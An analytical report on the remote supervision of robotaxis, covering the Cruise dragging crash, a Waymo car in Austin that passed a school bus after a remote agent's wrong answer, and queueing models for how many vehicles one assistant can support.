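The most serious accident involving Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors, shows how much depends on that history. The fullest account, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, consists of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither is independent. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

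At about 9.29 pm, a Cruise car with nobody on board was waiting at a red light, and a Nissan with a human driver was in the next lane. Both set off when the light changed. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

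| Time | Car and pedestrian | Remote staff in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s before | She enters the crosswalk | |
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her | |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over and drags her | |
| Within seconds | | A 3-second video of the impact arrives |
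| Within 5 s | The car is still moving | Live video and sound connect |
| 5.8 s | The ADS registers a wheel fault and begins to stop | |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | |
| 3 min | | A 14-second video arrives, without the dragging |
| 8 min | Emergency services are at the scene | Responders ask staff, through the car, to keep it still |

According to Exponent, the second movement began with the ADS misclassifying a frontal collision as a side collision. If it had classified the collision correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, the ADS responded by trying to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS did not recognise that the car was there and drove on.

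The left-side wide-angle camera showed the woman's lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The ADS detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, and this fault caused the car to stop. Without it, the car might have driven up to 100 feet further to find a place to stop.

Cruise filed a recall of the software on 7 November 2023, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* identifies the ADS's collision-detection component and states that pulling over when the car should stay put could increase the risk of injury. Another document in NHTSA's recall file adds that the problem could arise when a pedestrian is low on the ground in the car's path.

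### What the remote staff saw

The remote staff received footage of the accident in pieces. The first video ended with the impact. The live connection opened after the car had begun to pull over. The 14-second video that arrived three minutes later showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her into the car's path, but not what followed the stop. The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, became available only at 2.14 am, after Cruise had taken the car back to its premises and started to copy the data.

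About ten days after the collision, a Cruise employee interviewed two remote operators about what they had seen. According to the employee's notes, one saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and added that "you could see and hear the bumps". The other saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise had made mass redundancies in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the employee's notes are the only record of their accounts. Fortune (2024) concluded that the investigation had reconstructed nearly everything about the accident except exactly what the remote team saw.

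The two accounts fit the timeline if the first operator was watching the short video or a delayed stream, since the impact happened before the live connection opened. Neither account shows that either operator understood, while the car was moving, that the woman was under it. The next day, a NHTSA official asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, answered "Yes" without specifying when. It would have been obvious eight minutes after the impact, because the rescuers were asking for the car to stay still.

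During Cruise's preparation for the same meeting, Wood proposed saying that remote assistance had characterised the accident as a "minor collision" and that pulling over was therefore a permissible response. The timeline contradicts this explanation too, because the movement began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped, too soon for a person in Arizona to have triggered it. Cruise later told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car had started the movement on its own, and that remote staff gave their first input after the final stop.

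Whatever the operators understood, little of it reached others. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did so after two minutes. Cruise's incident team first classed the accident as minor, and the company's crisis managers worked through the night without a clear account of the dragging. At 3.45 am Wood deduced from data held at the remote assistance centre that the dragging had occurred, and told his colleagues. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee had known of the dragging that night, but Koopman notes that this finding does not cover the remote operators, who were contractors.

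More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but Cruise did not point it out when it briefed the DMV and NHTSA. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. If the remote operators had written a short log as events unfolded and handed it over directly, the company could not have based its first public statements on the belief that the car had stopped at once and stayed there.

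### Whether a person could have prevented the second movement

The vehicle stopped for only 0.05 seconds before moving again, too briefly for anyone to intervene. Germany's limit on delay in remote driving is four times as long, and the remote staff were probably not yet connected.

A command to stop could at most have shortened the dragging, which lasted about seven seconds. Exponent cites research in which drivers needed two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. If the live pictures appeared five seconds after the impact, an operator with that response time would have pressed a stop button seven or eight seconds after the impact, when the car was already slowing down. Even if the connection had opened when the car set off, the command would have arrived after two or three seconds of dragging. These estimates assume that an operator who has just connected can respond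 as quickly as a driver who has been watching the road, which the timings collected by Mutzenich and colleagues make unlikely.

Such a command would still have been useful. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged the woman another 80 feet, which would have taken about seven seconds at the highest speed it reached. An operator might have understood in time to prevent some of the dragging.

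A safety driver in the car would have had a much better chance than a remote operator of recognising the collision and stopping. Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver would have felt the impact and would probably have had a foot on the brake already. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver might also have slowed the car before the first impact, when a pedestrian was standing in the next lane with traffic coming towards her.

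Remote supervision could hardly have prevented the first impact, because a person watching a screen in Arizona could not have reacted in the fraction of a second that a computer could have used. Whether the car itself could have avoided the impact is a separate dispute. Exponent calculated that it would have avoided the woman completely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, as she landed in its lane. It requested braking about half a second later. Yet Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted when the Nissan hit her, two seconds earlier still. These statements are hard to reconcile, and Koopman seems right that the physics allowed the car to stop.

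### Holding the car until somebody has looked

No person could have reacted in time to prevent the second movement, so the car itself would have had to wait. Koopman proposes a brief hold after a detected collision, so that remote staff can assess the scene before the car moves again. He also argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. The ADS had detected the collision, so it could have started such a hold. While the car stood still, it would have mattered little whether the operator took thirty seconds or two minutes to understand the scene.

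Holding the car until an operator released it would not have been enough by itself, because the operator could have released it by mistake. Suppose the screen had shown the ADS's diagnosis of a side collision and a button to approve pulling over. A reconstructed scene might have omitted the pedestrian, since the ADS was no longer tracking her. An operator who thought the accident was minor might well have pressed the button.

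Camera pictures would have helped only if the operator had looked at the right one. Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president for global government affairs, was in the meeting where Cruise showed San Francisco officials the nine-camera video on the morning after the accident. She told Quinn Emanuel that she noticed the car move again but not the dragging. The connection was poor, and she had not been told what to look for. Her experience still suggests that a viewer can easily miss a pair of legs in one picture out of nine. After a collision, a display should therefore enlarge the views closest to the wheels and mark the areas that no sensor covers.

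The operator would also have needed the recording from before the stop, and a simple rule that the car must not move until everyone who was near it before the impact is visible somewhere else. The short video already showed a woman in front of the car. If no camera then showed her walking away or lying clear of it, the operator had sufficient reason to refuse to let the car move, even without seeing her legs. The bumps on the audio were another reason to refuse.

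The main objection to a hold is that it leaves cars standing in the road. Before this accident, Cruise had been harshly criticized for robotaxis that blocked streets and fire engines, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the decision to pull over so quickly. A hold after every minor collision with another car would block roads more often, and on a fast road the stopped car might cause a second crash. If the link also failed, the hold would last until somebody reached the car, which took Cruise's roadside staff 10 to 15 minutes that night.

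These drawbacks are a reason to limit the hold rather than reject it. Cruise's software already distinguished collisions with motor vehicles and other large objects from those with anything that might be a person, and it treated the woman as a possible person throughout. A hold that applied only to collisions with a possible person would have stopped the car in San Francisco and left most minor contacts between vehicles unaffected. On a street with a 25 mph limit, making sure that nobody is under the car is well worth blocking a lane.

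Other companies may not have adopted this principle. Waymo's cars are meant to pull over without waiting for a person to confirm a collision, and the company did not explain to Senator Markey how the cars check for someone underneath. Germany's duty to investigate before restarting might not have helped in the Cruise collision, because it applies once a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition, and the Cruise car was still trying to reach one. To cover that case, a rule would have to apply from the moment the car detects a collision.

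## The Austin school bus: wrong advice that the car followed

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistance agent whether the bus's signals were active. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. There was no collision. The case directly tests the claim by all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

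### What happened at the bus stop

The main source is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of investigation HWY26FH007 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

East Oltorf Street has two through-lanes in each direction and an eastbound left-turn lane, with no barrier between opposing traffic. At about 7.55 am a westbound bus stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms (hinged stop signs) stuck out from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers who approach such a bus to stop and remain stopped. It was daylight and clear, and the road was dry.

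The Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left eastbound through-lane, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. While stopped, the Waymo car sent its prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, and so did the vehicle behind it.

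Six vehicles therefore passed the bus. The Board identifies only one as automated and calls the other five passenger vehicles.

The Board has established the positions, the question, the answer and the car's movement. Its account omits the time between question and answer, the pictures the agent saw, the replies the agent could choose from and the ADS's own estimate of whether the signals were active. The Board has not determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the Board has.

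Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. This seems unlikely, because the car had already stopped for the bus and the stop arms were still out when it drove past. A picture a few tenths of a second old would have shown much the same scene as a current one. A delay of many seconds could have misled the agent, but no published evidence suggests there was one.

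The Board has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). As of September 2026, the Board had not revised its account of the January event. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation would probably take 12 to 14 months, which points to early 2027, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24 months. Lung and Carlson (2026) point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the Board can only make recommendations, though companies usually adopt them.

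### Earlier violations by the car alone

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months, and the company attributed many of these violations to its software. An early case prompted the federal investigation described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 22 September 2025, a car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near pupils who were getting off, and down its left side past the stop arm.

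Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The ADS has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could determine that it was obstructing the bus and set off again. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Its description of the fault does not mention remote assistance.

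A lawyer for the Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because the update took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet, but that does not explain the later violations. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and its transport director said that two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists three in December and one on 12 January, which brought the district's total for the school year to 24.

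| Violations | Published explanation |
|---|---|
| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | The car alone: the ADS judged that it was obstructing a priority vehicle |
| Austin, 11, 13 and 19 December 2025 | None |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | The car asked, and an agent gave a wrong answer |
| Austin, 14 January and 25 March 2026 | None |

An agent may have contributed to some of the unexplained cases or to none. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) describes a video of the 19 December incident in which the car appears to slow without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross the street. The car seems less likely to have been waiting for an agent's answer in this case, but a video from a bus cannot show whether it had sent a request.

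The November update was meant to keep a car stopped once it had stopped for a bus. On 12 January the car stopped and stayed there until it received the answer, so the update may have worked as intended. Correcting how the software treats priority vehicles would not prevent a person from releasing the car by mistake.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had reported the update complete, and NHTSA intends to determine their causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

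Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers do perform badly. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, and five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But nobody has published how many buses each group met in Austin, which a fair comparison needs. The district's police also said that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's cars share one ADS, so they are more like one repeat offender than 24 separate ones.

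### Why the car did not reject the answer

The companies' assurances differ in strength. Interiano wrote in Aurora's reply that a lorry acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". May Mobility's ADS must validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Motional's will not proceed if it detects a risk, such as an object in the planned path, and Nuro designs its system to override any input that could create a risk. Waymo claimed the least, saying that its ADS "can also reject" suggestions if it deems this appropriate. The Austin case is compatible with Waymo's claim, since the ability to reject advice does not guarantee that the car will reject bad advice.

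To conclude that advice cannot cause harm, the companies need several premises:

- The ADS checks all advice before acting on it.
- Whatever makes the advice dangerous is something the ADS can detect.
- The ADS can detect it early enough to avoid harm.
- If the advice conflicts with what the ADS detects, the ADS takes the safer course.

The Board does not say in its account whether the car checked the agent's answer. If the car checked for obstacles, it probably found none, since a vehicle had just driven past in the next lane. That check would not have detected the danger, which was that the answer was false.

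The main weakness in the argument is that the ADS has less evidence for checking an agent's answer to a factual question than for checking a path the agent proposes. It can compare a path with the positions of the cars, kerbs and people it has detected. The path and the positions come from different sources, so one can reveal an error in the other. When an agent answers a factual question, the ADS has only the evidence that failed to settle the question. It can reject the answer if it gathers better evidence or if the answer contradicts its other data, but its original uncertainty doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

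A collision check also comes too late for some dangers. Traffic has to stop for a school bus because a child may step out from behind it, and the sensors can't yet detect a child hidden by the bus. In its recall report, Waymo argued that the sensors kept working normally while its cars passed buses. Working sensors do protect people, but they can't prevent every collision. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Waymo stated that its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Waymo estimated from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, so the braking made the impact much slower, but a car already waiting behind a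 stop line would not have hit her.

The premise about conflicts is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because a car asks only when the answer could change what it does. Suppose an ADS puts the chance that the signals are active at 50%, and agents answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", the calculated chance falls to 1%. If the ADS had started at 90%, it would still fall to about 8%:

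(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

These numbers are invented, but they show how an ADS could rely on the agents' good record and follow a wrong answer despite its own strong evidence against it. If it ignored every "No", it could never be misled into moving, but there would be no reason to ask.

A narrower claim still holds. An ADS that works properly will not follow advice into an object it has detected, and no one has shown that the Waymo car would have done so. The claim does not cover a rule that protects people the car cannot yet see, or a false answer about a signal.

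A remote worker who can correct the ADS's mistakes can also mislead it when it is right, though the companies could reply that people help far more often than they harm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a case where a person helped after the ADS had missed a hazard. A Zoox car drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026, braked hard, and then reversed under a remote worker's guidance. Markey (2026) accepts, even in his letter asking NHTSA to investigate, that remote assistants may be an important redundancy.

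### Automation bias in both directions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. An agent with this bias might assume that a car that sends a question about a bus has already accounted for the dangerous possibilities, or that it will reject a bad answer. The companies' assurances encourage the second assumption.

The software may also rely too much on the person. This is a design choice rather than a psychological bias, but its effect is similar. If the ADS treats the agent's answer as a fact, it stops giving weight to its own evidence of flashing lights. The agent and the car can then each depend on the other for a check that neither makes.

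Too little trust also causes errors. An agent who has answered hundreds of needless questions may come to expect the next one to be needless too. A car that discounts its agents' answers will stay stopped for a parked bus whose lights are off.

Nobody has published evidence that any of this influenced the Novi agent. The other traffic may also have influenced the agent, since drivers who keep passing a bus make it look as if its signals are off. Vehicles in the lane beside the bus also passed between it and the Waymo car, and could have briefly blocked the cameras' view.

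### How the question was worded

The car's prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its lights were off, or that the agent could not see any lights. The car should wait in the last case, but a one-word answer does not distinguish it from the others. "Signals" is also ambiguous, because drivers often use the word for direction indicators.

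A better prompt would specify what the agent has to look for, such as "Are red lights flashing, or is a stop arm out?" It would also include "cannot tell" as an answer, which would count as a reason for the car to stay stopped. The Board has not said whether Waymo's screen had such an option.

The wording of the question also matters because it determines which answer releases the car. In Austin, an agent who looked briefly and noticed no signals would naturally answer "No", and "No" let the car go. If the question had been "Can you confirm that the stop arms are folded in?", the same quick look would have led to a "No" that kept the car in place. This wording would not help with agents who tend to agree with any prompt, since they would answer "Yes". Asking the agent to click on the folded stop arm would make a careless release harder but add a few seconds.

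A company could also ask the agent whether the car may pass the bus. This would remind the agent of the consequence of the answer, but the agent would have to judge the whole scene, including children near the kerb, rather than just look at the bus as the original question required.

### Safeguards and their costs

A second agent could answer the same question without seeing the first reply, and the car would move only if both agreed. If each agent wrongly clears a bus once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both will do so once in 10,000. But independence is unlikely, because both agents see the same camera images and read the same wording. If half of the first agent's errors come from a view that would mislead anybody, both agents will wrongly clear a bus about once in 200 times.

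Requiring the second opinion only for answers that let the car proceed would limit the extra work. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If 5,000 encounters each needed 30 seconds from a second agent, the total would be about 42 hours a week, roughly one full-time job. That is little extra work for a fleet of this size, although most of it would fall in the hours when children travel to and from school.

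Waiting by default needs no extra staff while the bus is loading. The car would stay until its own sensors detected that the lights were off and the arms folded, or until the bus had left. On East Oltorf Street, the waiting car would not have held up anyone entitled to proceed, since other drivers also had to stop. But a broken-down bus, or a parked one that the ADS keeps misreading, could hold the car in its lane indefinitely. The fault behind the recall came from an attempt to avoid a related problem, a stationary car obstructing a bus. Having a senior agent review the scene after a set time would resolve most such cases better than letting the ADS decide that it has waited long enough.

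The car could also send evidence with its question, such as an enlarged view of the bus's side, the preceding ten seconds of video, and a mark wherever the ADS has detected a red light. Video is better than a still picture because a flashing light is dark part of the time. The marks, like any diagnosis from the ADS, can misdirect the agent, so the screen could show the unmarked video first and add the marks after the agent gives a provisional answer, though the exchange would take longer.

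Finally, a company could limit what an answer may override. The car can accept "Yes, the signals are active" at once, because that answer makes it more cautious. It should accept "No", which removes a protection, only if its own evidence of active signals is weak. It should also keep checking for signals after it moves off, and stop again if it detects an extended stop arm before it reaches the bus. The ADS could then reject a false answer, which the German duty to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre does not guarantee when the car has misread the scene. However, more cars would get stuck on mistaken detections, and some would need a worker to come and move them.

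The limit on overrides seems the most valuable of these measures because it still works if both agents make the same mistake. But it depends on the ADS recognising a stop arm reasonably well, and the car in Austin was unsure about the stop arm. When both the car and the agent are unsure, the only safe option is to wait.

In November 2025 the school district demanded a simpler measure, that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day, and Waymo refused. It would also have kept the car off East Oltorf Street at 7.55 am on 12 January.

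## How many vehicles one person can supervise

A control room can easily spare a second agent to check an answer, or a senior one to review a stuck car, only if its staff have time. That depends largely on how many vehicles each person supervises. The best-known figure is Waymo's, about 43 cars per agent, calculated from the roughly 70 agents and 3,000 cars that McNamara reported in February 2026. McNamara classed operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, and Waymo has not confirmed 43 as a planning figure. The other six companies that replied to Senator Markey gave no staff numbers.

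### What 43 cars per agent can mean

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes Waymo's agents as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis", which works out to 43 per agent. This ratio overstates how many cars each agent supervises at once, because agents don't watch any cars between requests and the total includes cars that are parked or charging.

Mileage gives a better idea of the workload. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty round the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven. Assuming the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent.

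These numbers are consistent with very different request rates. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, the cars could be asking for help about every 6 miles, with each agent answering 60 requests an hour and busy half the time. They could also be asking about every 57 miles, with each agent answering six requests an hour and busy for three minutes of it. Waymo has disclosed neither the request rate nor the handling time, so an outsider cannot tell which is closer to the actual rate.

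The 70 also include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on one collision. McNamara wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, along with expected trips and mileage, to make sure it has enough staff. A company may therefore employ many agents because its cars often need help, or because it wants short waits at the busiest hour.

### Fan-out: how many robots one person can keep going

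Before robotaxis existed, Olsen and Goodrich defined "fan-out" in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as an estimate of how many robots one user can operate effectively at once. They derived it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person needs to deal with the robot.

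One robot therefore takes up this share of a person's time:

attention demand = interaction effort ÷ (neglect time + interaction effort)

Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

If a car drives unaided for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise 60 such cars, a fan-out of 60. Fan-out depends heavily on how long the supervisor takes to understand the scene. Mutzenich and colleagues cited times of 29 seconds when the request for help included a reason and 162 seconds when it did not. For a vehicle that runs for an hour between problems, these times give fan-outs of about 125 and 23, so stating the reason would let one person supervise about five times as many vehicles.

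*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, later replaced neglect time with activity time, the period in which a robot makes progress after a command, and divided it by interaction time to get fan-out. A car moves almost only while somebody steers it, so its activity time and interaction time are nearly equal and the fan-out is close to one, which means one person cannot drive two cars at once.

### Where fan-out fails

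The formula treats interaction effort as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expected it to rise with the number of robots. The supervisor has to choose which robot to help, recall or rediscover its situation, plan what it should do and express the plan as a command. With more robots, choosing takes longer, and rediscovering a robot's situation gets harder because people can hold only a few things in working memory. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the difficulty of rediscovering the situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robot.

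In a pool like Waymo's, software chooses the next car and the agent doesn't have to remember the rest of the fleet, so the agent's effort need not grow with fleet size. But Olsen and Goodrich warned that a person may take longer to understand a robot's situation when software selects the robot, because the person doesn't know why it chose that one.

Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots at random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept making progress. This overestimated how long people actually left the robots alone. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading into a dead end, or set it short goals because they did not trust it with longer ones.

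With driverless cars, the error can arise without any distrust. Neglect time ends when a car's performance becomes unacceptable, whether or not the car detects the problem. Fan-out calculated from request logs is therefore too high if cars make mistakes without requesting help.

A company could also raise its fan-out by making its cars slower, since a slow car takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The formula uses only averages. A supervisor with 60 cars that each need one minute of help an hour could serve them all only if the requests came one after another. In practice, requests overlap, so some cars have to wait, and at other times the supervisor is idle.

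### Random requests and the wait for a free assistant

Call centres have the same difficulty, and many estimate their staffing with Erlang C, a formula that A. K. Erlang published in 1917. Goodall (2020) applied it to remote supervision in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that any free assistant can take any request, and that requests wait in line if nobody is free.

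The load, *a*, is the number of requests per hour divided by the number one assistant can complete per hour. It equals the average number of assistants at work. With *m* assistants on duty, the chance that a request has to wait is:

P = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m−1)! + X), where X = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

The mean wait, counting requests that an assistant answers at once, is P divided by the team's spare capacity. Spare capacity is the number of requests the whole team could complete in an hour minus the number that arrive in an hour.

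If three assistants support 100 vehicles and each request takes 60 seconds, the team can complete 180 requests an hour. When each vehicle asks for help once an hour, 100 requests arrive and the load is 1.67. The formula gives P = 0.30, and dividing this by the spare capacity of 80 requests an hour gives a mean wait of about 13 seconds. At 1.75 requests per vehicle-hour, the team has room for only five more requests an hour, P rises to 0.95 and the mean wait is about 11 minutes. The last column of the table shows a fleet and staff ten times as large, with the same ratio of vehicles to assistants.

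| Requests per vehicle-hour | Share of time each assistant is busy | Mean wait: 100 vehicles, 3 assistants | Mean wait: 1,000 vehicles, 30 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.6 s | Practically none |
| 1 | 56% | 13 s | 0.01 s |
| 1.5 | 83% | 84 s | 3 s |
| 1.75 | 97% | 11 min | 1 min |
| 1.8 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

All these control rooms have about 33 vehicles per assistant, but the mean wait depends on the size of the fleet and how often the vehicles request help. It ranges from no wait at all to one that keeps increasing as the queue grows.

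Vehicles in the larger fleet wait less because random fluctuations in requests partly cancel out. If requests average 100 an hour, the hourly number typically varies by about 10, or 10%. If they average 1,000, it varies by about 32, or 3%. A large team also clears a backlog faster. At 1.75 requests per vehicle-hour, three assistants can reduce a backlog by five requests an hour, and thirty can reduce it by fifty.

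For a company that wants to save on staff, the most useful result is that waits rise steeply near full capacity. Raising the rate from 1 request per vehicle-hour to 1.5 adds about 70 seconds to the small fleet's mean wait, and raising it from 1.5 to 1.75 adds another ten minutes. A software change that makes cars slightly more cautious, or a week of roadworks, could be enough to cause the second increase.

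An equally small change can shorten the wait. If the company in the example followed Zoox's practice and took 15 of its 100 cars off the road when they were averaging 1.75 requests per hour each, the mean wait would fall from 11 minutes to about 80 seconds.

### What the model leaves out

The 11-minute wait is a long-run average. A queue so close to capacity takes more than a day to settle at that level, so a rush of an hour or two would end before the average wait got that long. A real queue also cannot grow without limit, because a waiting car sends no second request, so at worst all the cars in a fleet of 100 would be stationary.

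Erlang C also assumes that every request stays in the queue until an agent answers it. Waymo says its cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers. This shortens the queue, but it probably leaves agents with the harder cases, which take longer than average.

A few long sessions can use up the spare capacity. Suppose that one request in 100 needs ten minutes of remote driving after the first minute. The average time per request rises only from 60 to 66 seconds, but the team's limit falls from 1.8 to about 1.64 requests per vehicle-hour, so a team that was barely keeping up with 1.75 would fall behind.

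Goodall used the model to estimate how many people could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. The estimate assumed that each vehicle would request help once per 397 hours, the rate at which safety drivers or software disengaged the automation in Waymo's test cars in California in 2018, and that each request would take five minutes. About 19,000 people working 12-hour shifts would be enough. In the busiest hour, each person on duty would cover more than 4,000 vehicles. If each vehicle requested help once per hour, the total would rise to 7.2 million.

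Goodall acknowledged that a disengagement is not the same as a request for help. Test drivers started some of the disengagements, and a future car might ask for help more often because the test cars had missed situations that needed a person. The estimate is therefore little use as a forecast, but it does show that the number of staff needed depends mainly on the request rate and the time per request. For the national fleet, tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion raised Goodall's staffing estimate by only 6.3%. A small fleet would need a much larger increase. In the example with 100 vehicles and one request per vehicle-hour, the same reduction in the chance of having to wait would take 15 assistants instead of six.

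### When many vehicles ask at the same time

The advantage of a large fleet depends on requests being independent. A common cause, such as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, can make many cars request help at once. If 30 of the 100 cars do so and each request takes a minute, three assistants need ten minutes to answer them all. Thirty assistants would take just as long to answer 300 requests from a fleet of 1,000.

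Goodall modeled a mass evacuation that put an extra million vehicles on the road in the peak hour. During the night shift, 57% of requests would have to wait. Goodall gives the average wait for these as 8 seconds, but the formula gives the average over all requests, so those that queue would wait about 14 seconds on average. The result is reassuring only because Goodall keeps the rate at one request per car every 397 hours. A disaster that closes roads or disables traffic lights would raise the rate for each car as well as the number of cars. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) repeats Goodall's national estimate under the heading "Staff Cannot Support Remote Operation".

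*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models arrivals in groups instead of one at a time. It calculates how many remote operators an urban fleet of driverless taxis needs with batch sizes of 100, 250 and 500. For 1,000 vehicles, even the largest batches require no more than one operator per vehicle, which the paper treats as evidence of great potential for efficiency. That may be true for the smaller batches, but one operator per vehicle saves no staff and is far from the one person for 40 cars that a company might hope for. Staffing planners have to decide how large a batch the control room must handle, and a log of ordinary days is a poor guide to that.

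### Experiments with several vehicles at once

Queueing theory assumes that the assistant completes each request equally well, so experiments are needed to find out what happens to a person's attention. The most direct evidence on watching vehicles comes from a Coventry University study, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, in which 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry. They had to identify vehicles that might need manual intervention and pass them to a separate remote operator.

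In most earlier studies the same person both watched and intervened, so the results depended on how long and complicated the interventions were. The Coventry team therefore measured performance, workload, situation awareness and decisions for watching alone. They concluded that one person can safely monitor up to five vehicles, according to Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. The finding concerns services such as driverless buses, delivery vehicles and robotaxis on fixed routes, according to Rogerson (2025) in *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*.

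Five vehicles per watcher is a sensible starting point for planning a trial, but a weak basis for a law. A simulator study with 24 participants can show that performance declines as vehicles are added, but it can't measure how often a professional would miss a rare danger in the seventh hour of a shift. The result also holds only if another operator is free to take over each vehicle the watcher identifies.

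Too little work may also be a problem. Newcastle University (2024) led a study of remote drivers who monitored a Level 4 vehicle and had to step in when the system required it. A reading task that took their minds off the road slowed their reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 71 metres. Decisions about what the vehicle should do came 4.2 seconds later. The study did not test how many vehicles a person can watch, and reading is different from attending to a second car. But a supervisor who turns to another vehicle also stops attending to the first, and one who watches a single uneventful vehicle for hours may start to read.

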